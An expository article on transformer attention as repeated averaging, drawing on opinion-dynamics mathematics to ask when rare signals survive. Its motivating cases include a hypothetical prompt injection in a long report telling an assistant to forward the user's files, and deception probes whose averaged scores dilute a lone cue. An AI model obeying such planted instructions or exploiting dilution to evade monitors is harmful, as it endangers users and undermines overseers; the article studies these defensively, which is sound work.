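# Attention as repeated averaging and the survival of rare signals in transformers

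## Attention, averaging and what counts as a rare signal

A transformer is a neural network that turns a text into a sequence of vectors and mixes them with one another in each layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models still follow it. The mixing step, attention, gives each vector a weighted average of other vectors, with weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves. A large model repeats this step dozens of times.

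One unusual value among many barely moves an average. In models where people repeatedly average their opinions, the group comes to agree, and a view that only one member held at the start nearly disappears. If attention is averaging, the same might happen to information that matters a great deal but appears only once.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a report of 100,000 tokens (units of text, usually words or parts of words). An attacker has planted one sentence in the report, an instruction to forward the user's files. The sentence is about fifteen tokens long, or 0.015% of the input. If attention simply averaged the input, we would expect the sentence to have almost no effect.

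Monitoring is a second case. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. A monitor can use a probe to score every token of a reply for signs of deception, then average the scores. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built such probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes requests. In their high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens were template markers identical in both classes, and they removed these tokens because they diluted the averaged signal. The dilution is worse when only one token in a reply hints at deception, because its score is averaged with the scores of all the other tokens.

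Averaging would protect the user in the first case and keep the overseer from seeing the signal in the second. Which of these happens depends on how much of the averaging picture holds in a real transformer layer.

### Inside a layer

The model first converts each token into a vector, and "token" below refers to both the unit of text and its vector. In the original transformer, the vectors had 512 coordinates. Each layer changes the vectors in two steps, attention and then a feed-forward block.

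Attention runs in several parallel units, the heads. Each head multiplies every token by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The score between token $i$ and token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d_k$ so that scores do not grow with the dimension. In a model that generates text from left to right, a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so token $i$ draws only on itself and on what precedes it. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total. With tokens as rows $x_j$, the head's output for token $i$ is

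$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

The numbers $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights, and $W_V$ is the value matrix.

The original model had eight heads per layer, each working in 64 dimensions. The layer multiplies each head's output by a further learned matrix and sums the results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to the usual description, in which the layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies once. A residual connection then adds the summed result to the token's old vector.

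The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), comes next. It applies two learned linear maps with a nonlinear function between them, and is followed by a second residual connection. The MLP processes each token separately. Rigollet (2025) stresses in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* that tokens interact only in attention. Normalisation steps rescale each vector to a standard size. Vaswani and colleagues put them after each residual addition, whereas the GPT and LLaMA models normalise before attention.

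The model usually predicts the next token using only the last token's vector after the final layer. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) base their analysis in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* on this point. Anything earlier in the input, including an injected sentence, can affect that prediction only if attention carries information from it to the last position.

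### Why a head is an average

The softmax divides positive exponentials by their sum, so the weight matrix $A=(a_{ij})$ is row-stochastic, meaning that each row consists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A head computes $AXW_V$, where the rows of $X$ are the tokens. Since $W_V$ is linear, the head can transform the tokens before or after averaging them and get the same result. Each coordinate of the average $AX$ lies between the smallest and largest values that the visible tokens have in that coordinate.

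Stacking attention layers repeats the averaging, and an average of averages is still an average. If $A$ and $B$ are row-stochastic and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then $(BA)\mathbf{1}=B(A\mathbf{1})=B\mathbf{1}=\mathbf{1}$, so the rows of $BA$ also sum to one. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) starts from this property. Vaswani and colleagues had already written that averaging over positions reduces "effective resolution", and they introduced multiple heads partly to counteract this.

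A small example shows what one head does. Take three tokens with two coordinates, the first for ordinary content and the second for the signal: $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Only the middle token carries the signal. Let the query and the key of each token both equal its first coordinate, so that $d_k=1$. Token 3 then has scores 2, 1 and 1, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72. With the causal mask in place, the full weight matrix is

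$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.731&0.269&0\\0.576&0.212&0.212\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the value matrix leaves its input unchanged, the head's output for token 3 is $(1.576,\,0.212)$, which contains about a fifth of the signal from token 2. The output for token 2 contains 0.269 of the signal. A second layer that only applied the same weights to these outputs would leave 0.102 of it at token 3 and 0.072 at token 2.

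The other parts of the layer change the result considerably. With the residual connection, token 2 becomes $(2.731,\,1.269)$. Its signal coordinate has grown, but its ordinary coordinate has grown more, so the ratio of signal to ordinary has fallen from 1 to 0.46, and normalisation preserves only that ratio. A different value matrix could discard the first coordinate and multiply the second by five. Token 3 would then receive $(0,\,1.06)$, which is the whole signal, through a weight of only 0.212.

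The size of the original value matters too. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019) criticises weighted averaging as a model of how people form opinions, because it lets one individual pull a whole group anywhere by moving far enough. In the example, a signal coordinate of 10 at token 2 would deliver 2.12 to token 3 through the same weight. Normalisation limits how large a token's values can get.

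Some recent models depart from exact averaging by adding to the softmax denominator a learned term $\exp(s)$ that belongs to no token. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes this design in full. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, according to *Heads of Security* (2026), the head discards this extra share without rescaling the rest, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. With $s=0$, token 3's weights in the example would sum to 0.93. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the result equals the ordinary weighted average times a single factor between 0 and 1. This factor can shrink the head's output to nearly zero, but it doesn't change the tokens' relative weights.

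### What makes a signal rare

A rare signal is information carried at first by only one or a few tokens among many. The vectors of those tokens can be any size, and the words need not be surprising. An injected instruction, for example, may consist entirely of ordinary words.

The words "at first" are needed because attention heads copy signals between tokens. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic action as moving information from one token to another, and they show that which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it moves. A signal that begins in one token may be present in hundreds a few layers later, when it is no longer rare in any useful sense.

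We can trace a rare signal by comparing two inputs that differ only in the tokens that carry it. The difference between the model's vectors for the two inputs at a given layer and position is what remains of the signal there.

### Three meanings of "washed out"

The difference may just have become small, which makes the signal fainter. *When Hidden States Drift* (2026) gives an example in which a token receives an attention weight of 0.01 and its information is largely lost from the head's output vector. But the model keeps each token's keys and values in memory, and a later query can still give that token a large weight, so a signal that is faint at one position can be at full strength at another.

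A signal can become faint without being erased. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer that generates text left to right, two different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initialisation and a finite number of ordinary training steps. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts that produced the same vector. They also recovered exact prompts from internal vectors, but their algorithm needs the vectors at every position. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they left an efficient method to future work.

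Real models, however, round their numbers, and rounding can make a signal unrecoverable at the available precision. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1 after rounding. The same 0.001 would survive in a coordinate of its own, because bf16's rounding error shrinks with the size of the number. Barbero and colleagues proved that, for certain pairs of inputs in which one is the other with its last token repeated, the final vectors grow arbitrarily close as the inputs get longer, provided that positional information fades with distance. Past some length, bf16 cannot distinguish the two vectors. This is consistent with the results of Nikolaou and colleagues, who list reduced precision among the ways their guarantee can fail, and whose test prompts need not include pairs this close.

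Finally, later computation may not use a signal even when it is recoverable. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, describe a task in which a model is given a list of names paired with duties, then some distracting text, then a question about one name. On trials that the model gpt-oss-20b got wrong, a probe on its internal vectors still identified the right duty 73% of the time. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) offers a geometric account of such gaps for two-answer questions. The model's output layer can use only one fixed direction in the vector space, but the information may lie along another, which a probe can learn because it is free to use whichever direction separates the answers.

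A model's output scores can contain information about the correct answer even when the model chooses the wrong one, so an error doesn't show that the output layer discarded that information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the correct label is 0 or 1, and the model's scores for the two answers are 0 and the label minus 2. The model always chooses the first answer because its score is higher, but the second score reveals the label perfectly. They also compared decoders on a late checkpoint of the small model Pythia-1.4B and, on the model's errors, detected no advantage for the internal vector over the output scores.

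Leaving information unused is also often harmless. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to vision-language models and asked whether a particular object was present. Linear probes recovered the colours, materials and number of the background objects with near-perfect accuracy, although the answer required none of them. They stress that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model acts on it.

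A defender wants the planted sentence to be recoverable but unused, so that the assistant can report that the document contains an instruction without obeying it. The same outcome makes it possible to monitor for the deception cue, since a probe needs the cue to be in the activations but doesn't need the model to express it. If rounding erased the cue, no probe at that position could detect it, but a better probe might detect a cue that is only faint.

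### The comparison with opinion averaging

Transformers resemble models of opinion closely enough that *The consensus problem for opinion dynamics with local average random interactions* (2022) treats their equations as those of a consensus model with local averaging. In the simplest such model, the DeGroot model, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a fixed weighted average of others' opinions. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, also read transformers as a consensus algorithm, but note that, unlike the usual models in control theory, transformers have weights that depend on the tokens and a value matrix. The comparison could also fail because of several other parts of the transformer layer.

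| DeGroot model | Transformer |
|---|---|
| The weights stay fixed | Each layer computes new weights from the current tokens |
| Agents average the opinions as they stand | The value matrix can enlarge, shrink or reverse what a token contributes |
| There is one average per round | Several heads average with different weights, and the layer sums them |
| The average replaces the old opinion | The residual connection keeps the old vector and adds to it |
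| Nothing happens between rounds | The MLP and normalisation change each token separately |
| An opinion is typically one number | A token has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and heads can use separate ones |
| Influence can run both ways | Under a causal mask, it runs only from earlier tokens to later ones |
| The weights sum to 1 | With a learned extra term in the softmax, they sum to less |
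| Rounds continue without limit | The number of layers is fixed: 96 in GPT-3 |

Rank collapse is the convergence of all token vectors to one common vector or direction as depth grows. Proofs of it differ mainly in which entries of the right-hand column they keep.

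## When repeated averaging ends in agreement

For a group that fits the left-hand column of that table, mathematicians know exactly when repeated averaging ends in agreement. The psychologist John French described such a group in 1956 to measure social power, a person's ability to shape what the group ends up thinking. Each member moved to the plain mean of the opinions they could see, including their own. DeGroot (1974) allowed any weights in the average. His members were experts who each held a probability distribution and needed a common one, though the method works as well when an opinion is a single number. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) recount this history in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*. They report that an earlier proposal had defined the experts' consensus as the equilibrium of a betting game, and finding it meant solving an optimisation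 problem. Averaging was much simpler and did not require any expert to know everyone else's opinion.

Let $x(t)$ be the column of the $n$ agents' opinions at round $t$, and let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that agent $i$ gives agent $j$. Each agent's weights sum to 1. The DeGroot model is

$$x(t+1)=A\,x(t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x(t)=A^t x(0).$$

The group's long-run opinions therefore depend on the powers of one matrix, $A$. If opinions are vectors, $A$ acts on each coordinate separately, so everything below holds for each one.

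### Averages stay within the starting range

If every opinion in a group is at most 0.6, every weighted average of those opinions is also at most 0.6. So the highest opinion never rises from one round to the next, and likewise the lowest never falls. For vectors, the corresponding bound is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the starting points. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those points as corners. Each round's opinions lie inside the hull of the previous round's, so no opinion leaves the original hull.

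This gives a simple test for pure averaging, which Pokharel and Dantu (2026) applied to groups of language models in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. They arranged three copies of a model in a ring, where each copy saw one neighbour's answer and revised its diagnosis of a patient over five rounds. The probability the copies gave to the correct disease often rose above the highest starting value of any copy, which averaging cannot produce with any set of weights. They then added a term to the averaging model for a hidden belief that kept pulling on each agent's opinion. For Llama-3.1-70B, the model with this term explained 44% of the variance in the changes between rounds on held-out runs, against about 5% for averaging alone. For gpt-oss-20b, the extra term made the predictions worse.

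A transformer layer can also move tokens outside the hull, as in the earlier example, where the value matrix multiplied the signal by five.

### Which groups agree

A shrinking range need not shrink to a point. Suppose agents 1 and 2 listen only to each other and themselves, and agents 3 and 4 do the same. Each pair settles on a common opinion, but nothing brings the pairs together. Or suppose two agents each adopt the other's opinion outright:

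$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

They swap opinions in every round and never settle.

A group avoids both failures if it is strongly connected and aperiodic. Both properties are defined on a graph with an arrow from $j$ to $i$ whenever $i$ gives $j$ a positive weight. The group is strongly connected if every agent can be reached from every other by following the arrows. It is aperiodic if the lengths of its loops have no common divisor above 1. In the swapping pair, every loop has even length, so the pair is periodic. An agent who gives some weight to its own opinion has a loop of length 1, and one such agent is enough to make a strongly connected group aperiodic.

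Golub and Jackson (2007) state the standard result in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that opinions in a strongly connected group converge from every starting point if and only if the group is aperiodic, in which case everyone ends up with the same opinion. The intuition is that, while opinions differ, someone with the lowest opinion must listen to someone with a higher one, and someone with the highest must listen to someone with a lower one, so the lowest and highest opinions move closer over time.

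A group can reach agreement without being strongly connected. A set of agents is closed if its members give no weight to anyone outside it. A closed set is minimal if it contains no smaller closed set. Proskurnikov and Tempo's general theorem is that the group agrees from every starting point exactly when it has only one minimal closed set and that set is aperiodic. Agents outside that set can give weight to anyone, as long as they don't form another minimal closed set.

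An equivalent test by Berger, reported in the survey *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), is that some power of $A$ has a column without zeros. This means that after some number of rounds, at least one agent's starting opinion has reached everybody. All of these conditions depend only on which weights are zero, not on how large the weights are. An attention matrix that stayed the same in every layer would pass Berger's test at the first power, because softmax gives every visible token a positive weight and the first token is visible to all.

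### Whose opinion the group adopts

When a group agrees from every starting point, the rows of $A^t$ all approach the same row, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$. The agreed value is then a weighted sum of the starting opinions:

$$x_\infty=\sum_i s_i\,x_i(0).$$

The number $s_i$ is agent $i$'s influence, and $s$ is the influence vector. We can find it without computing any powers. Starting the clock one round later replaces $x(0)$ by $Ax(0)$ but leaves the final value unchanged, so $s\,x(0)=sA\,x(0)$ for every possible $x(0)$. That requires

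$$s=sA,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_j=\sum_i s_i\,a_{ij}.$$

So $s$ is the left eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries sum to 1. An agent's influence is the sum of its listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives it, so an agent gains little from having many listeners if no one else listens to them.

In French's model with three people in a row, each person hears only those next to them. The two at the ends give half their weight to themselves and half to the middle person, who gives a third to each of the three. Proskurnikov and Tempo compute influences of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. If the middle person starts at 1 and the others at 0, the group settles on 3/7. When listening is mutual and everyone splits their weight equally, as here, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people they hear, counting themselves. If a thousand people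 all listen equally to everyone, a lone dissenter has an influence of 0.001. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, which depends on how the influence is spread.

*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) explains the same result with a random walk. A walker starts at agent $i$ and at each step moves to an agent with probability equal to the weight its current agent gives that agent. Agent $i$'s opinion after $t$ rounds is the average of all the agents' starting opinions, each weighted by the probability that the walker is at that agent after $t$ steps. The group agrees when these probabilities no longer depend on where the walker started, and $s_j$ is the long-run probability that it is at agent $j$. Google's PageRank scores web pages in a closely related way.

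### How fast agreement comes

Suppose $A$ has a full set of eigenvectors, as every matrix in this section does except those that change with time. We can then write the starting opinions as a sum of patterns, each of which $A$ multiplies by its own eigenvalue in every round. The pattern with eigenvalue 1 is agreement, which does not change. In a group that reaches agreement, all other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. The one with the largest absolute value, $\lambda_2$, belongs to the pattern of disagreement that lasts longest, which shrinks like $|\lambda_2|^t$.

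For French's three people, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2 and −1/6. Each round halves the slow pattern, $(1,0,-1)$, in which the two ends disagree and the middle person is halfway between them.

The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $-1/\log|\lambda_2|$, so it grows quickly as $\lambda_2$ approaches 1. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, everyone keeps a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ on their own opinion and spreads the rest equally. If they spread it over the whole group, including themselves, $\lambda_2=1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, disagreement takes 69 rounds to halve. After 96 rounds, the number of layers in GPT-3, 38% of the disagreement would remain. Divisions within a group also slow agreement, because opinions pass slowly between factions whose members mostly listen to each other.

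How quickly agents agree does not determine how much influence each one has. They agree after one round whether they all copy one leader or all weight everyone equally, but the leader has all the influence in the first case and everyone has the same influence in the second.

### Three agents who can only look back

Three agents with uniform weights are enough to show what a causal mask does to repeated averaging:

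$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1/2&1/2&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Agent 3 starts out perfectly fair, with a third of its weight on each agent. To see what repetition does, follow the random walk from agent 3 and ask how likely it is to be at agent 2 after $L$ steps. It must stay at agent 3 for some number of steps $k$, move to agent 2, and stay there for the remaining $L-1-k$. Adding up the possibilities gives agent 2's weight in agent 3's opinion:

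$$\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\left(\tfrac13\right)^k\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^{L-1-k}=2\left[\left(\tfrac12\right)^L-\left(\tfrac13\right)^L\right].$$

The weight of agent 3's own starting opinion is $(1/3)^L$, and agent 1 has the rest.

| Rounds | Agent 1's weight in agent 3's opinion | Agent 2's weight | Agent 3's own weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
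| 3 | 0.787 | 0.176 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

Agent 2's opinion also depends less and less on its own starting value, which has a weight of $(1/2)^L$ after $L$ rounds, or about 0.001 after ten.

The influence vector is $(1,0,0)$. Agent 1 hears nobody else, so it forms a closed set and never changes its opinion, while the others keep averaging that opinion into their own. Golub and Jackson prove that agents outside the smallest closed sets always have zero influence. The whole group therefore converges to agent 1's opinion, so a dissenter affects the final agreement only if it is in first place.

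A longer line behaves the same way and needs few extra rounds. From position $i$, the walker jumps to a random position between 1 and $i$, which on average halves its distance from position 1. If it starts from position $n$, its expected distance from position 1 after $L$ steps is $(n-1)/2^L$, and the probability that it has not yet arrived there is at most this large. With 100,000 agents and 30 rounds, the bound is below 0.0001. If attention worked like this, an instruction placed anywhere after the first token of a long report would have less than 0.01% of the weight in the last token's vector.

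### When the weights change every round

If the weights change from round to round, as they do between a transformer's layers, the opinion model becomes $x(t+1)=A(t)\,x(t)$, and the product $A(t)\cdots A(1)A(0)$ determines how the starting opinions combine. The range of opinions still cannot grow, because each step is still an average. But the influences no longer come from the left eigenvector of a single matrix, and the second eigenvalues of the separate matrices no longer determine the speed of agreement. If the group agrees, all rows of the product approach the same row, whose entries are the influences.

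We can still bound the speed by asking how much any two agents' weights have in common. For agents $i$ and $j$, add up the smaller of the two weights that they give each member of the group:

$$o_{ij}=\sum_k \min(a_{ik},a_{jk}).$$

This shared part contributes equally to both new opinions. Only the remaining weight, $1-o_{ij}$, can make them differ, so they differ by at most $1-o_{ij}$ times the old range. If $o$ is the smallest overlap between any two agents, each round multiplies the range by at most $1-o$, which is called the Dobrushin coefficient. Wang, Sennhed and colleagues (2026) use this coefficient in *Intransigence or compromise*, a study of negotiations in which the weights change after every vote. In the three-agent causal example, the smallest overlap is 1/3, between agents 1 and 3, so the range shrinks by at least a third in every round. The same is true for any sequence of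 matrices with at least that much overlap.

Agents can reach agreement even if some rounds don't connect them all. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018) give a widely used sufficient condition in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*. For some fixed $\delta>0$, all agents must give themselves a weight of at least $\delta$, and every other weight must be either zero or at least $\delta$. For some fixed number $T$, the arrows from any $T$ consecutive rounds, taken together, must also provide routes from at least one agent to all the others. The opinions then converge to agreement exponentially fast. The weights may depend on the opinions, because the theorem applies to any resulting sequence of matrices that meets these conditions. In that case, a dissenter's share of the influence can change with the dissenter's opinion.

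The minimum weight matters, as a two-agent example from Hegselmann and Krause (2002) shows. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, they let agent 1 ignore agent 2, while agent 2 listens to agent 1 less and less. If agent 2's weight on agent 1 in round $t$ is $1/t$, starting at $t=2$, the fraction of the original gap left after round $T$ is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\left(1-\frac1t\right)=\frac1T,$$

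which goes to zero. Agent 2 comes round completely, though slowly. If the weight is $1/t^2$, the product tends to 1/2, and agent 2 stops halfway. All the weights are positive in both cases, but in the second their sum over all rounds is finite, so agent 2 hears too little to be fully persuaded.

Softmax weights are always positive but can be arbitrarily small. A theorem that assumes a minimum weight therefore applies to a transformer only if something limits how far apart its attention scores can be.

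### Two ways for disagreement to last

Real groups often stay divided. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson found that a very broad class of models led to universal agreement, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a split community. One answer is an agent whose opinion never changes. If there is only one such agent, and its opinion reaches everyone, the whole group comes to share it, as in the causal example. With two such agents, the group stays divided. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example in which a third agent gives equal weight to both their opinions and its own, and settles midway between them.

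The Friedkin–Johnsen model makes stubbornness a matter of degree. Each agent returns part of the way to its first opinion in every round:

$$x_i(t+1)=\theta_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\theta_i)\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

The stubbornness $\theta_i$ runs from 0, which gives the DeGroot rule, to 1, which gives an agent who never moves. If the group is strongly connected and at least one agent is stubborn to some degree, the opinions converge to

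$$x_\infty=\big(I-(I-\Theta)A\big)^{-1}\Theta\,x(0),$$

where $\Theta$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\theta_i$. The result is still a weighted average of starting opinions, but every agent can have a different one. Hegselmann and Krause report an example with four people who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third is completely stubborn, and the others have a stubbornness between 0.2 and 0.3. They finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Under the DeGroot rule with the same weights, all four would end at 75.

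For example, five agents weight everyone equally, and each has a stubbornness of 0.1. One dissenter starts at 1 and the others start at 0. Under the DeGroot rule, everyone would reach 0.2 after one round. With anchoring, the dissenter finishes at 0.28 and the others at 0.18. The lasting gap equals the stubbornness, however large the group. Among 100,000 agents, the dissenter still ends at about 0.1, but everyone else ends at 0.000009, so the dissent is almost undetectable in the other agents. A residual connection also preserves some of a token's old vector, but it carries forward the previous layer's vector rather than the original one.

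A dissenter can gain far more influence by becoming more stubborn when outvoted. Wang and colleagues put the same five agents through a series of discussions, each starting from the opinions in which the last one ended. With stubbornness fixed at 0.1, the group eventually agrees on 1/5. They then added a vote after each discussion and made any agent whose opinion was too far from the result completely stubborn in the next discussion. The dissenter now stays at 1 until the others rise to 9/14, which is close enough for it to start compromising. The group then agrees on 5/7, so the dissenter's influence has more than tripled even though no agent gives it a larger weight.

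The weights in the Friedkin–Johnsen model can also change over time. Abedinzadeh and Akyol (2025) prove conditions under which such versions are stable in *Stability and Robustness of Time-Varying Opinion Dynamics*, and Proskurnikov and Tempo note that many of them lead to lasting disagreement.

In bounded confidence, the model that Hegselmann and Krause study in most detail, each agent takes the plain mean of all opinions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its own. Agents have no attachment to their first opinions. In simulations that started with 625 random opinions between 0 and 1, Hegselmann and Krause found 38 surviving opinions for $\varepsilon=0.01$, two camps for $\varepsilon=0.15$ and agreement for $\varepsilon=0.25$.

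The camps form from the edges inwards. Agents with extreme opinions have neighbours on one side only, so they move towards the centre and gather into dense clusters. The clusters then draw in opinions from the sparse regions around them until a gap wider than $\varepsilon$ opens. The gap cannot close again, because agents on each side average only their own side's opinions and so stay within that side's range.

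Suppose one dissenter holds the opinion $d$ and the other $n-1$ agents all hold 0. If $d\le\varepsilon$, every agent averages over the whole group, so all of them hold $d/n$ after one round. If $d$ is even slightly larger than $\varepsilon$, the dissenter keeps the opinion $d$ forever and influences nobody.

Disagreement can last forever only because the cutoff is sharp. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz et al., 2026) uses a smooth alternative, in which the weight between two agents is proportional to $\exp(-\gamma|x_i-x_j|)$ and each agent's weights sum to 1. This is a softmax with closeness as the score, whereas an attention head can learn to give high scores to tokens quite unlike the query token. If nine agents start at 0 and one starts at 1, with $\gamma=10$, the dissenter initially gives the other nine a combined weight of about 0.0004. After 96 rounds,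 the gap has narrowed by only about 5%. But as it narrows, the weights across it grow and it closes faster, and the ten agents agree within 300 rounds.

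## When the agreed value is accurate, and why a lone fact is lost

A group can agree completely and still be wrong. Golub and Jackson ask when the value it agrees on is accurate. In their setting, each agent starts with a noisy measurement $x_i(0)=\mu+e_i$ of one true value $\mu$, such as the temperature of a room. The errors $e_i$ are independent and have mean zero. The agents then follow the DeGroot rule until they agree.

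### The condition for a wise crowd

The influences $s_i$ sum to 1, so the agreed value is

$$x_\infty=\sum_i s_i(\mu+e_i)=\mu+\sum_i s_i e_i.$$

It is right on average, whatever the influences are. How far it typically misses depends on its variance. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, independence gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_\infty)=\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2.$$

We can read $1/\sum_i s_i^2$ as the number of independent measurements whose average would be as accurate as the agreed value. This number is 1,000 for a thousand agents with equal influence, but only 1 if they all copy one leader. For French's three people in a row, with influences of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, it is 49/17, or about 2.9.

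Let $s_{\max}$ be the largest influence. The sum of squares is at least $s_{\max}^2$, since that is one of its terms. It is at most $s_{\max}$, since $s_i^2\le s_{\max}s_i$ for every agent and the influences sum to 1. Therefore

$$\sigma^2 s_{\max}^2\;\le\;\operatorname{Var}(x_\infty)\;\le\;\sigma^2 s_{\max},$$

and the variance goes to zero exactly when the largest influence does.

Golub and Jackson call a sequence of groups wise if the agents' final opinions converge to the truth as the groups grow. They prove that the sequence is wise if and only if the largest influence tends to zero. The errors may have different variances, as long as none falls below some fixed positive level and all measurements lie between 0 and 1. The theorem takes two limits in order, first letting each group talk until it agrees and then letting the group size grow.

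### How a few agents keep their influence

When listening is mutual and everyone splits their weight equally among the people they listen to, the agreed value fails to become accurate as the group grows only if one person keeps a fixed fraction of all the connections.

With unequal or one-way listening, a small group can also mislead everyone. Suppose every agent outside a set $B$ gives at least a share $\pi$ of its weight to members of $B$, either directly or through others after some number of rounds. The combined influence of $B$ is then at least $\pi$ times the influence of everyone else, so

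$$s_B\ge\pi(1-s_B),\qquad\text{or}\qquad s_B\ge\frac{\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

If everyone gives a combined 10% of their weight to five newspapers, the five together have an influence of at least 0.09, and at least one of them has an influence of at least 0.018. Adding more readers doesn't lower these minimums. Golub and Jackson call such a group prominent.

The weight an agent receives matters only relative to the weight it gives out. In one of their examples, a central agent gives a total weight of $\delta$ to the others, and each of them gives the centre $1-\varepsilon$ and keeps the rest. The centre's influence is $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon+\delta)$. If each of the others gives the centre only 1% of its weight, and the centre gives them a total of 1% of its own, the centre still has half the influence.

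In another example, the agents stand in a long line. Each gives 90% of its weight to the agent in front and 10% to the agent behind, except the first agent, which has no one in front and gives the 90% to itself. Only one other agent listens to the first agent directly, but the first agent's influence is about 0.89 because almost everything anyone hears came from the front of the line.

Two conditions together rule out these cases. No small group may receive vastly more weight than it gives out, or ignore nearly everyone else. In the exact version of the first condition, the size limit for a "small" group can grow slowly with the size of the society.

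Accuracy, like influence, is unrelated to how quickly the agents agree. Agents that keep most of their weight on their own opinions agree slowly, whether they spread the rest equally or all give it to one agent. The agreed value is accurate in the first case and no better than a single measurement in the second.

### One agent holds 1 and the rest hold 0

Now suppose that the agents aren't measuring a common value. Agent $k$ knows something that nobody else does, which we represent by an opinion of 1 for agent $k$ and 0 for everyone else. The agreed value is then

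$$x_\infty=\sum_i s_i\,x_i(0)=s_k.$$

A sequence of groups is wise if and only if the largest influence tends to zero. Under the same condition, a lone fact vanishes whichever agent holds it. The condition that removes one agent's error therefore also removes one agent's knowledge, because both enter the average as departures from what the others hold.

An unwise group preserves a lone fact only if the fact starts with one of its few influential members. The influences sum to 1, so their average is $1/n$ in every group of $n$ agents. A fact that starts with a random member of a group of 100,000 therefore has an expected final value of 0.00001, and at most ten members of any group can have an influence of 0.1 or more. The causal group in the previous section is an extreme case, because it adopts the first agent's opinion, including its error, and loses every fact that starts with another agent.

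This argument works only if the weights do not depend on who holds the fact and the rounds continue until the group agrees. The other agents must also hold 0, which is different from having no opinion, and the lone opinion must be bounded, since a more extreme opinion moves the group further. Attention can break the first condition because a head can give a high score to the token that carries the fact, wherever that token is.

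### Thermometers and smoke alarms

If a hundred thermometers in one room have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. If one of them reads 10 degrees too high, the mean rises by only 0.1 degrees, which is what we want. The highest reading would be a poor estimate because, with normally distributed errors, it would be about 2.5 degrees too high on average even if no thermometer were faulty.

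Suppose one of a hundred smoke alarms, each in a different room, is sounding. If we count a silent alarm as 0 and a sounding one as 1, the mean is 0.01 and the maximum is 1. A rule that calls the fire brigade when the mean exceeds one half would miss the fire, but it would work if it used the maximum instead.

The thermometers all measure the same temperature, so each reading is evidence about what the others should show. Each alarm monitors only its own room, so 99 silent alarms are no evidence against a fire in the hundredth room, and a single sounding alarm is enough to show that there is a fire somewhere.

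If the other readings were exactly zero, a mean of 0.01 would still show that one alarm had sounded, but noise can hide that signal. Suppose each alarm instead reports a smoke level, which is 0 in a normal room and 1 in a burning one, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The burning room's reading is ten standard deviations above normal. However, the fire raises the mean of a hundred alarms by only 0.01, which is also the standard deviation of that mean, so the fire is hard to distinguish from noise. With 10,000 alarms, the fire would raise the mean by only a tenth of its standard deviation.

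Averaging $n$ equally noisy readings multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt n$ if every reading contains the signal, but divides it by $\sqrt n$ if only one does.

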